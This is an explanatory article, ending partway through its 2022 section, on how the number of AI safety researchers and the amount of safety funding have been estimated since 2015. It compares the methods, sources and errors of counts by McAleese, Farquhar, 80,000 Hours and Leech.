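# Growth in alignment researcher headcount and safety funding since 2015

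## What counts as an alignment researcher and as safety funding

Technical AI safety is research on making advanced AI systems behave as intended. It covers alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model) and testing systems for dangerous behaviour, but not policy work or advocacy. Alignment research, strictly, is the part that studies how to make a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, although many people who count researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that the field had about 300 full-time researchers, and his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated about 600.

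Alignment research seems to have moved faster since about 2022, when large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, became widely available. This may be because more people and money went in, because each person got more done, or both. Separating these explanations requires an estimate of output per researcher, such as the number of papers divided by the number of people who produced them. Economists call this growth accounting. They subtract the part of output growth that more inputs explain and look at what remains. Errors in counting the inputs distort that remainder. If a headcount leaves out half of the newcomers but their papers still count as output, the researchers on the list look more productive than they are.

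### People at the edge of the field

Safety researchers have no register or licence, so anyone counting them has to choose a definition. In his 2022 count, McAleese defined AI safety by its purpose, as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, roughly the risk that such systems destroy humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort conference papers and defined safety mainly by subject, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They describe their definitions as the main design decision of the study. The count also depends a good deal on how strictly a definition is applied. Their first screening kept 3,172 papers as safety, and a second pass, which dropped papers where safety was only a side note, left 2,182. A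 second model agreed with the first on 85% of the decisions in that pass, but much of this agreement would be expected by chance because most papers survive the pass.

Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour correct when someone tampers with its inputs. Silva and Oduro count it as safety research if the model is a language model or an agent, and as ordinary reliability research if it is a narrow vision model. A professor who worked on fooling image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2024 would therefore enter their headcount somewhere in between, even if the methods were much the same. This choice also has a large effect on funding estimates. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, McAleese estimated that universities contribute between $220,000 and $64 million a year to safety research, depending mostly on how much neighbouring academic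 work is counted.

An engineer at an AI company who trains a product to refuse harmful requests is harder to classify. The work makes a system behave as intended, and Silva and Oduro's list of safety topics includes both alignment training and safeguards. But much of it is product work that yields no findings people outside the company can use. McAleese counted teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, and he conceded that companies may employ many more people who work on safety some of the time. Leaving out pure product work seems right when measuring the pace of research, but an outsider reading a company's team page often cannot tell which kind of work an engineer does.

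Trainees on short fellowships are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to that. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for research statistics, defines FTE as the hours a person actually spends on research in a period divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period, and no one can exceed one FTE in a year. A trainee who works full time for three months is therefore a quarter of an FTE for the year. A headcount, however, depends on when and how it is taken. Suppose a programme takes 40 fellows from June to August and nobody for the rest of the year. A count on 1 July would give 40 people, and a count on 31 December would give none. The average over the year is 10, as is the number of FTEs, while the number of people who took part at any time is 40.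 The OECD prefers a count on one fixed date, the same for every organisation.

Trainees are numerous enough to affect the headcount of so small a field. The largest row in McAleese's 2022 table is "Other", with 80 of the 277 people. It includes independent researchers, master's and doctoral students, and participants in training programmes. A reader commented that one such programme, MATS, had about 31 fellows that summer. At three months each, they would come to about eight full-time equivalents.

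### Three ways of counting people

An organisational count adds up estimates of the safety staff at each organisation on a list. Both of McAleese's counts use this method. In 2022 he ranked his evidence from most to least reliable: web pages that name an organisation's researchers, answers from people who work there, bylines on its publications and posts, and LinkedIn's staff figures. He described each organisation's final number in the 2025 count as an intuitive guess based on its team page, LinkedIn and its outputs.

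Counts usually err by leaving people out. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum sent McAleese a list of organisations missing from the 2025 count, he replied that he had never come across them in his search. Most of the missing people probably work at universities, because a safety researcher in a large computer science department belongs to no safety organisation. McAleese told Vaipan, a user of the same forum, that he suspected academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations, so the true total could be much higher than his model implied. Double counting, by contrast, makes totals too high. An early version of the 2022 table had a row for writers on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, until a reader pointed out that four or five of its top authors already worked for organisations elsewhere in the table. In the 2025 data, Apart Research appeared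 twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. Readers were able to catch both mistakes because the counts publish every row.

Author counts start from papers instead. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller filtered the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 with keyword lists and a language model, and found 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics with 20,690 authors. Of these authors, 9,634 had written only on safety, about sixteen times McAleese's figure for 2025. Most of the gap comes from people with only one paper in the collection. Only 4,564 of all the authors had two or more, including 1,233 of the safety-only authors. Six people who each spend a month on a paper add six to an author count but only half a person to an FTE count. The total also covers six years, so it includes people who have since left.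 Author counts are therefore far too high as a measure of labour, but they also omit people who publish outside the chosen venues. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, and Silva and Oduro excluded preprints, workshops, journals and company reports, which safety organisations use heavily.

Surveys and directories rely on people identifying themselves or on volunteers adding them to a list. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used a directory, the AI Watch database, to estimate that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, including those in policy. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. McAleese also cites a figure from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Of its roughly 2,000 highly engaged members in 2021, about 450 worked on AI safety. Such a count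 misses nearly everyone outside the movement. The number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. McAleese takes this as evidence of growth in policy research, and some of it surely is, but established scholars can add the tag in a minute without changing their research.

### Three ways of counting money

The most common source of data on safety funding is the grant database, a funder's public list of its grants, with their amounts, recipients and dates. McAleese's funding overview adds up the grants in several funds' databases, the largest of which belongs to Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). These databases record each grant precisely but don't cover other funding. McAleese's main chart omits smaller funds, academic grants, most individual donations and the money AI companies spend on their own teams.

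Databases usually record grant commitments, which are promises of money that the recipient may receive and spend over several years. In 2021 Open Philanthropy committed $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. If the whole grant is counted in 2021, funding appears to jump that year and fall the next. Spread evenly, the grant is $2.2 million a year. Some promised money may never arrive, as happened to recipients of the FTX Future Fund in 2022. Spending is the better measure for explaining research output, because money meant for a researcher's salary in 2025 doesn't fund any research in 2021.

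Double counting arises when one fund finances another. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and by McAleese's estimate spent about $4.3 million on AI safety that year. Adding the two funders' totals would count much of the $3.1 million twice, so McAleese subtracted such transfers from Open Philanthropy's figure. Government programmes can raise the same problem. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Adding the whole programme to Open Philanthropy's grants would count that $5 million twice. The OECD manual separates the sector that pays for research from the sector that performs it, and a total based on only one of the two avoids double counting.

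Budgets show what an organisation or government plans to spend in a year. Accounts come closest to showing what it actually spent, but they seldom separate technical research from other spending. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that AI products run on. McAleese describes the taskforce's remit as communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation, so counting the full sum as research funding would overstate how much went to research.

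Companies publish neither grants nor safety budgets, so the remaining method is to multiply team size by cost per employee. McAleese worked out the cost from the tax returns of two non-profit research groups. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, and he settled on a rule of thumb of 2. Using guesses for the size and salaries of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, he estimated that they spent about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The total would be about $26 million at the institute's ratio and about $53 million at Redwood's. McAleese thinks the estimate is conservative, since companies probably spend much more on computing than non-profits do. A funding figure calculated from a headcount cannot be used to check that headcount, because a wrong guess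 about team size makes both wrong.

### Growth rates, and growth that is only better counting

The annual growth rate is the constant yearly percentage increase that would turn the first figure of a series into the last. If the first figure is A, the last is B and t years lie between them:

annual growth rate = (B / A)^(1/t) − 1

The doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double at growth rate g, is:

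doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Suppose a field grows from 100 people to 250 in five years. The ratio of the two counts is 2.5, and its fifth root is about 1.20, so the field has grown by about 20% a year, doubling every 3.8 years. The calculation uses only the first and last counts, so an error in either can change the result substantially. If the first count missed 50 people, so that the true figure was 150, the growth rate falls to about 11% and the doubling time rises to 6.8 years. This matters in practice because early counts of safety researchers are the smallest and the least certain.

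Coverage, the share of the field's people or money that a count includes, can also change from one count to the next. In the following hypothetical example, the field does not grow.

| | First count | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 400 | 400 |
| Coverage | 50% | 80% |
| People counted | 200 | 320 |

The bottom row shows growth of 60%, or 17% a year, only because the second count used a longer list. The measured growth factor is the true growth factor multiplied by the change in coverage, and the two counts alone are not enough to separate them. Recounting the earlier year with the later list removes the effect of the longer list.

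McAleese did something close to this in 2025, and his figures for past years rose. A reader noticed that the new series had more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the old one had fewer than 50. McAleese said this was likely because he had found more organisations and had given each one its present staff number for every year since its founding, whereas in the 2022 model each one grew steadily. Using present staff numbers inflates the early years and so makes growth look slower than it was. Comparing the original 2022 total with the 2025 total makes growth look faster than it was if the list of organisations became more complete in between.

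Counts of safety papers can rise just because the whole field is growing. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's study accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share would have nearly tripled its papers. Silva and Oduro therefore report safety papers as a share of all accepted papers. The extra papers still reflect work that researchers did, so a study of output per researcher needs the number of safety papers as well as their share.

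## 2015 to 2021: from a few million dollars a year to tens of millions

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit less than a year old, for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. The gift followed a conference on the future of AI that the institute organised in Puerto Rico. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, announced that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to subjects such as economics, law and ethics.

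The institute awarded the money through an open competition. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that nearly 300 teams applied and 37 of them would share about $7 million over up to three years. The institute kept the other $4 million of Musk's gift for later.

These sums exceed $10 million because Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to this round, for which Musk had capped his contribution at $6 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), its staff read the applications and concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Musk's money also had to be paid out in equal instalments of $2 million a year for three years, so part of the later instalments would have gone unused if some projects lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's grant could pay for the shorter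 projects, and many applicants agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

The average project received about $190,000, or $63,000 a year if it ran for three years, perhaps enough for one junior researcher. Most received less than the average, since the largest award was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), and the other 36 averaged about $150,000. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure on budgets drove away some strong applicants from leading universities, and it thought deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, was under-represented among the winners. Some of the $7 million went to work other than technical safety, including a study of AI's economic effects, a project on human control of weapons and a new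 policy research centre.

### Farquhar's budget count, 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar estimated the whole field's spending in these years in a post for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. AI Impacts also published the post as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He listed organisations that were explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, according to the organisations themselves or people in the field, and added up their budgets. If an organisation worked only partly on safety, he estimated the share spent on safety from its list of projects.

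Farquhar tried to count money in the year the work was done, so his figures are closer to spending than to grant commitments. He assumed that recipients of the Future of Life Institute's grants spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because money takes months to pass through a university's administration. For $7 million in grants, this comes to about $2.6 million in 2016 and $2.2 million in 2017. He had no budgets for companies, so he asked researchers inside and outside them how much time particular people spent on safety, then multiplied by $300,000 per full-time researcher, a loose guess that includes overheads and computing.

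His results, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, academia | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical safety, industry | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical safety, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| **Technical safety, total** | **0.95** | **2.35** | **4.66** | **5.66** |
| Strategy, ethics, outreach and other | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.90 | 3.40 |
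| **All AI safety** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |

In 2014, two organisations accounted for nearly all of the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did most of the technical work, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford mainly studied long-run strategy. Musk's gift was nearly six times their combined spending in 2014.

Technical spending grew by about 120% a year from 2014 to 2016. MIRI and companies contributed equally to the increase in 2015. In 2016, academia contributed just over half of the increase, mostly through the Future of Life Institute's grants, and companies contributed most of the rest. Because spending started so low, a few hiring decisions and one donor's gift account for this growth rate, which makes it a poor guide to later years.

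Part of the growth in spending also reflects higher costs for the same work. Several researchers left MIRI and the Oxford and Boston institutes for DeepMind and OpenAI, and Farquhar pointed out that someone who moved to OpenAI from a lightly funded non-profit post could cost about ten times as much in his model without doing ten times as much research. The 2016 industry figure of $1.6 million is probably also too high because, at $300,000 each, it pays for a little over five people for the whole year. Farquhar estimated that there were about five full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, with three to four in DeepMind's technical safety group and 0.5 to 1.5 at OpenAI and Google Brain, but most of DeepMind's had arrived just before the year ended.

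The forecast for 2017 is less reliable than the earlier figures. Farquhar called it a very loose guess, and he had not asked the new research centres how quickly they could hire. He left out a second round of Future of Life Institute grants and a centre that the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning. The forecast is $9.09 million in his table but $10.5 million on his chart, mostly because only the chart includes $1 million he assumed for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. He also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table shows a 61% rise, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million. These errors don't change the broad trend, but the figures aren't reliable to two decimal places.

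Farquhar's definition leaves out near-term AI policy. It also leaves out everyone who worked on verifying, auditing or explaining AI systems for reasons other than existential risk, because he thought the relevance of this work was too hard to assess. So the count covers people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety, and he claimed only that it describes that community moderately well.

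### Open Philanthropy's large grants

Farquhar worried that spending might fall in 2018, when many of the academic grants would end. By then Open Philanthropy, funded mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was giving on a much larger scale. It had named risks from AI a priority in 2015, and the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates Open Philanthropy's big increase in giving to about 2016. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. The OpenAI grant was more than three times Farquhar's forecast for the entire field that year.

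How much of that $30 million belongs in a count of safety research is debatable. A few months earlier, Farquhar had estimated that OpenAI employed at most one or two full-time equivalents on technical safety. Even if the team then grew quickly, it would have needed years to spend $30 million. Counting the whole grant as safety funding measures what a safety funder gave, which in this case is probably much more than safety researchers spent.

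Grants of this size also explain why Open Philanthropy's yearly totals fluctuate. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese found that Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, while the average was $1.67 million. A few very large grants raise the average, and a year's total depends heavily on whether it includes one of them.

Multi-year grants, such as those to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, add to the jumps. Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre in August 2016. It renewed that support in January 2021 with another five-year grant, which it now lists at $11,955,246, or $2.4 million a year, after revising the amount in April 2024. The table below shows both grants in millions of dollars, first counted in full in the year they were promised and then spread evenly over their terms.

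| | 2016 | Each year, 2017–2020 | 2021 | Each year, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised | 5.6 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Spread evenly | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Both rows total $17.5 million. The bottom row is much closer to what the centre could spend on researchers, although real spending is seldom even, and a new centre usually starts slowly because it has to hire first.

Hiring may have held the field back more than money did. Flint (2018), in *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*, listed several large funders that had recently entered the field and judged that they would give away more than existing organisations could use, if enough good projects existed. He was working from impressions, since most funders had not published how much they hoped to spend. If he was right, extra grants in these years would not have produced proportionally more research.

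### The estimates for 2019 and 2020

People most often compare Farquhar's figure with one from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which put spending on risks from AI at about $40 million in 2019. 80,000 Hours averaged the grants in Open Philanthropy's database over 2017 to 2019, because they are large and irregular, and made some small adjustments. It then guessed that other donors gave a total of $30 million a year to work on the long-term future and on building the effective altruism movement, and divided this sum among causes based on its impressions. It asked readers to treat the results as extremely rough.

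Farquhar's figure of $9 million for 2017 and 80,000 Hours' figure of $40 million for 2019 measure different things, so they don't show that funding more than doubled each year. Farquhar estimated spending and included company teams. 80,000 Hours averaged promised funding over three years and counted only donors who gave as part of the effective altruism movement, which leaves out company teams.

Two grants probably make up most of the $40 million. In 2019 Open Philanthropy promised $55 million over five years to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. With the $30 million for OpenAI, the total is $85 million, or $28 million a year averaged over three years. If 80,000 Hours counted both grants under AI, about $12 million a year remains for everyone else. Farquhar's forecast for 2017 was about $7 million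 excluding company teams. Funding still grew by this comparison, but by far less than in the headline figures. The three-year average smooths out jumps between years, but it still distorts long grants because it spreads a five-year promise over three years.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risk from AI in 2020. McAleese cites this range beside the other two estimates. The range is too wide to settle how fast funding grew. Starting from Farquhar's $3.28 million in 2015, funding would have grown 25% a year to reach the low end and 72% a year to reach the high end.

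### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

Cryptocurrency prices rose steeply in 2021, and some holders gave part of their gains to AI safety. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it $4 million. Together these gifts would have funded MIRI at its 2016 budget for eleven years. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, increased his giving to between $15 million and $20 million that year, much of it for AI safety. The *Timeline of AI safety* attributes most of the increase to the price of Ethereum and a pledge he made in 2020.

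The Future of Life Institute received far more than McAleese's chart of yearly funding shows. He included a cryptocurrency gift of $25 million to the institute but left out another worth $665 million, which was about twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety up to 2024 by his count. With that gift included, the 2021 total would have been far larger than any other year's on the chart, although the institute could have spent only a fraction of the money on research that year. Leaving it out is sensible for a series meant to track research, but the field had far more money available in 2021 than it spent, and no published total for the year gives both amounts.

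### Early headcounts

The early headcounts are even rougher than the funding estimates. Several are known only from a number in someone else's article, with no list of names to support it.

Farquhar's post gives a partial count for the end of 2016. MIRI had seven research fellows, and adding his figures for DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain brings the total at the largest technical groups to between 11 and 14 people. He also assigned $1.22 million to technical work in academia. If each university researcher cost $100,000 a year, that would pay for about 12 more people, bringing the total to around 25.

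This fits an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who wrote on Twitter in 2022 that the number of technical researchers had grown from about 30 in 2017 to about 100. That is about 27% a year. According to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he reached the later number by multiplying roughly ten groups by roughly ten researchers each. But Todd was looking back over five years, and counting groups misses people who worked alone or in ordinary university departments. McAleese's 2025 series, which inflates the early years, has more than 100 researchers in 2016.

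In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of whom he knew to be working full time. He also counted about 110 AI researchers who had published in 2019, using the yearly review of alignment research by the pseudonymous writer Larks. The table lists these counts with the other early estimates.

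| Year | People | Source | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 30 | Todd, in 2022 | Technical researchers |
| 2017 | fewer than 100 | 80,000 Hours | People working on how to make AI safe |
| 2019 | about 110 | Leech, from Larks's review | AI researchers with safety publications that year |
| 2019 | about 430 | 80,000 Hours | Committed effective altruists working on AI in any role |
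| 2020 | 37 | Leech | Full-time researchers who had posted on the Alignment Forum |
| 2020 | about 50 | Vox | Full-time technical researchers |

The range is wide mainly because the definitions differ. The 430 comes from a survey in which committed members gave AI as their area of work in about 18% of answers, and it includes policy, support and part-time work. The 37 leaves out anyone who never posted on one website, and MIRI had stopped publishing much of its research by default in late 2018. Leech also looked at the AI Watch database, which listed 778 people, but warned that many were inactive or worked on other risks.

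Only the estimates from Todd and Vox clearly cover the same group, full-time technical researchers. They rise from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2020, or about 19% a year. An error of ten people in either number would change this rate considerably. If the 2017 figure were 40, growth would be 8% a year, and if it were 20, 36%.

Dividing funding by headcount gives a rough check on both figures. Farquhar's forecast of $5.66 million for technical work in 2017 works out to about $190,000 for each of 30 researchers, which is plausible with overheads included. The $40 million for 2019, divided among the 50 people Vox reported for 2020, would be $800,000 each, far more than researchers at non-profits and universities cost. Either the count missed most of the people the money supported, or most of the money went to something other than full-time technical research. The grants to OpenAI and the Washington policy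 centre suggest that the second explanation accounts for much of the gap.

### Academic work outside the dedicated field

All these counts include only people who set out to work on AI safety. Leech argued in 2020 that they leave out a contribution of perhaps the same size from academics who had never joined the field. Research on making models robust or understandable can help with alignment even when the researchers have no interest in existential risk. Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, so only a small part of their research would need to be useful in this way to add up to a contribution of that size.

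To find the relevant share, he divided AI research into work on capabilities, which makes systems more powerful, and work on short-term safety, which makes existing systems safe. Let C and S be their shares of all AI research. Let CS be the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. The relevant share is then:

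relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Multiplying by the number of academics gives the number whose work is relevant. Leech then cut their contribution by 80%, assuming that such work does a fifth as much good as the same amount of research aimed directly at the problem. He described this discount as deliberately harsh. He also left out companies and every academic field except computer science. He counted university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI only in the dedicated field, to avoid counting them twice.

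His conclusion depends on how much academic AI research is relevant. With 84,000 academics and a discount of 80%, academia matches a dedicated field of 50 people if 0.3% of its AI research is relevant, and a field of 100 if 0.6% is, or about one researcher in 170. The argument appeals mainly because these shares sound small.

But the result depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of AI research is on capabilities and 2% on short-term safety, that 5% of capabilities work helps short-term safety, and that 10% of short-term safety work helps with the long-term problem (SL). Then 0.6% of AI research helps with the long-term problem, which is the work of about 500 academics, or about 100 dedicated researchers after the discount. If SL is only 1%, the answer falls from 100 to 10, because SL appears in both terms of the formula and the academic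 contribution is directly proportional to it. Leech accepted that the contribution would be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems.

The discount is just as uncertain. One commenter on the post wondered how much less useful research is when the people doing it are unaware of the long-term problem, and could imagine a loss of anywhere from 10% to 98%. With that discount, the 500 academics in the example would be equivalent to between 10 and 450 dedicated researchers.

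Leech's critics mostly disputed this discount. A commenter named Buck thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else would seldom solve its core problems. He gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right and estimated that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He concluded that the discount should be much larger than 80%. But on his figures academia still did the other 30%, a little under half as much as the dedicated field, which is less than Leech supposed but not negligible. In the example above, with 100 dedicated researchers, this corresponds to a discount of about 91%.

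Buck also questioned the examples. Leech had named nine useful academic ideas from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, a way to infer what someone wants from how they behave. But he had also said that two pieces of work from the dedicated field in 2019 alone seemed more significant than any of the nine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two groups contribute about equally. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he happened to know of. Another reader objected that most mainstream research improves AI's capabilities at least as much as its safety, so its net effect on safety could be small even if the techniques are useful.

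In a later comment on his own post, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", which seems about right. His estimate cannot show that academia contributed as much as the dedicated field, because reasonable inputs give answers that differ by a factor of ten or more. But it does make it hard to defend the assumption, in early counts of people and money, that academia contributed nothing.

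The omission also affects growth rates. Suppose the dedicated field doubled from 50 to 100 people while academics outside it contributed the equivalent of another 50 throughout. Total alignment research effort would have grown by 50%, from 100 to 150, but a headcount of the dedicated field would show growth of 100%. The headcount would give the right rate only if the academic contribution had also doubled.

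## 2022: a count of 300 researchers and the FTX Future Fund

In September 2022 Stephen McAleese published a count of AI safety researchers, broken down by organisation so that readers could check the total. He counted 277 technical researchers and 86 people in governance, policy and other non-technical work, which he rounded to 300 and 100. Most people who discussed the size of the field that year used round numbers between 100 and 200.

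When he published his count, the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder, had been making grants to safety researchers since the spring. The fund collapsed about two months later.

### How McAleese reached 277

The technical table in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* lists 21 organisations and university groups, plus an "Other" row. Each row has a best estimate, a 95% confidence interval and a rating of McAleese's confidence in it.

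He trusted staff web pages most, and they show the size of a small non-profit fairly well, but the large companies were harder to count. For DeepMind, he collected the publications with a safety tag and counted the different authors. For OpenAI, he first had to pick out the safety publications by hand. Counting authors includes engineers who helped with a single paper and misses staff who published nothing, which helps explain the wide ranges for these companies.

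| | Lower bound | Best estimate | Upper bound | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 15 | 80 | 150 | Medium |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 5 | 25 | 50 | Medium |
| DeepMind | 5 | 20 | 60 | Medium |
| OpenAI | 5 | 20 | 50 | Medium |
| Anthropic | 5 | 15 | 40 | Low |
| Redwood Research | 10 | 12 | 20 | High |
| 16 smaller groups together | 54 | 105 | 188 | Mostly high |
| **Technical total** | **99** | **277** | **558** | Medium |
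| **Non-technical total** | **41** | **86** | **203** | Medium |

McAleese's range of 99 to 558 comes from adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. The true total would be near either end only if almost every row were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel, and taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give a range of about 200 to 375. They are probably not fully independent, because the same person decided in every row who counted as a safety researcher. A reasonable range is therefore wider than 200 to 375 but narrower than McAleese's. Neither range allows for organisations he didn't know about.

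The low and high ends of McAleese's range differ by 459 people. The "Other" row accounts for 135 of that difference, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for another 135. For the "Other" row, McAleese counted everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in about six months and worked at none of the listed organisations. Most people who post on the site do so rarely. The curve he fitted to their output has about 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. One post in six months could come from a full-time researcher or from a student who wrote it over a weekend, so the row may include people who did little safety research. It also leaves out anyone who worked alone or at a university and never posted on the forum.

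The company estimates may be somewhat high. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese later estimated that DeepMind and OpenAI each had safety teams of 5 to 20 people, which puts his 2022 estimate of 20 at the top of that range. A commenter on the 2022 post later estimated that OpenAI's alignment team had 5 to 10 people in this period, although other OpenAI staff may also have worked on safety.

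### A growth rate from a single year

McAleese also reported that the number of technical researchers had grown by about 28% a year since 2000. He had counted them only once, so he had to reconstruct the earlier years. He took each organisation's founding date and assumed that its research staff had grown in a straight line from zero at its founding to its size in 2022. If an organisation began in year f and had N researchers in 2022, its size in an earlier year t is:

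researchers in year t = N × (t − f) / (2022 − f)

In this calculation, for example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI has 30 people and a founding date of 2016, so it gains five people a year and has 15 in 2019. McAleese added up the organisations' headcounts for each year and fitted an exponential curve to the totals.

Leaving aside the Alignment Forum, nine of the 17 organisations in the growth table began in 2021 or 2022, so many safety organisations were very new. But the growth rate also depends on the straight-line assumption, which McAleese had no data to test. The table below shows his figures under that assumption and under one that gives every organisation its 2022 size from the year it began, as he did in his 2025 count. Organisations that began in 2022 enter at full size in both columns.

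| | Straight line from zero | 2022 size from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10 | 25 |
| 2016 | 25 | 110 |
| 2018 | 54 | 160 |
| 2020 | 107 | 168 |
| 2021 | 137 | 197 |
| 2022 | 237 | 237 |
| Annual growth, 2016–2022 | 45% | 14% |

The same organisations, staff numbers and founding dates give growth of either 45% or 14% a year from 2016 to 2022, depending on how staff numbers are assumed to have grown. Only headcounts from the earlier years could show which rate is closer, and Farquhar's figures for the end of 2016 allow a partial check. The straight-line assumption implies eight safety researchers at DeepMind that year, but Farquhar put its technical safety group at three to four, most of whom had only just arrived. It implies 11 at MIRI, where Farquhar listed seven research fellows. The second assumption is much further off, with 20 at DeepMind and 15 at MIRI.

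Some of the growth comes from how McAleese built the table. McAleese counts the Alignment Forum as an organisation of 50 people that began in 2018, when the website opened, although independent researchers were working before then. Organisations that closed before 2022 are missing, which makes the early totals too low. If five researchers left one group to start another, the new group would add five people to the field's growth, because the old group's past numbers would no longer include them.

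McAleese didn't update this table when he corrected his main one, so it adds up to 237 people rather than 277. His forecasts also differ. The body of the post has the field growing from about 200 researchers in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028, which requires 31% a year, while the conclusion has it growing from 300 to 1,000 by 2030, which requires 16%. The model predicted 484 for 2025, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 604.

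### What readers corrected

Readers on two forums found many errors, and McAleese revised the tables over the following weeks. He lowered his count of researchers from 30 to 25 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and from 15 to 10 at MIRI. When a reader asked about research groups in Prague and at Carnegie Mellon University, he added both.

The non-technical table changed more. One reader argued that its total should be about 55 rather than 93, mainly because McAleese had counted whole organisations where only a few people studied AI risk. McAleese removed two organisations that had no full-time researchers in this area and cut Epoch, which studies trends in AI, from 10 people to 4. He also moved GoodAI to the technical table and added eight people at Rethink Priorities and five at Open Philanthropy. The additions nearly offset the cuts, so the total fell only from 93 to 86.

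They disagreed most about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy centre in Washington. The reader had heard that it had well under ten safety-focused researchers. McAleese kept his estimate of ten because he saw a core group of about five, 20 to 30 other staff and many publications, about half of them on AI governance. More data wouldn't settle this, because they disagreed about how much of a policy researcher's work has to concern AI risk for the researcher to count.

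### Why the estimates of 2022 differed

80,000 Hours' estimate of about 300 people included policy work as well as technical research, so it is not directly comparable to McAleese's 300. About two thirds of the people in the 80,000 Hours estimate, or about 200, were technical researchers, compared with 277 for McAleese. The next table lists technical researchers separately from each headline figure.

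| | Headline figure | Technical researchers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, on Twitter | 100 | 100 | Ten groups of ten |
| LessWrong post | about 150 | about 150 | Stated in passing |
| Effective Altruism Forum post | 100–200 | 100–200 | Stated in passing |
| 80,000 Hours, first estimate | about 300 | about 200 | Staff listed in AI Watch |
| McAleese | 363 | 277 | Organisational count |
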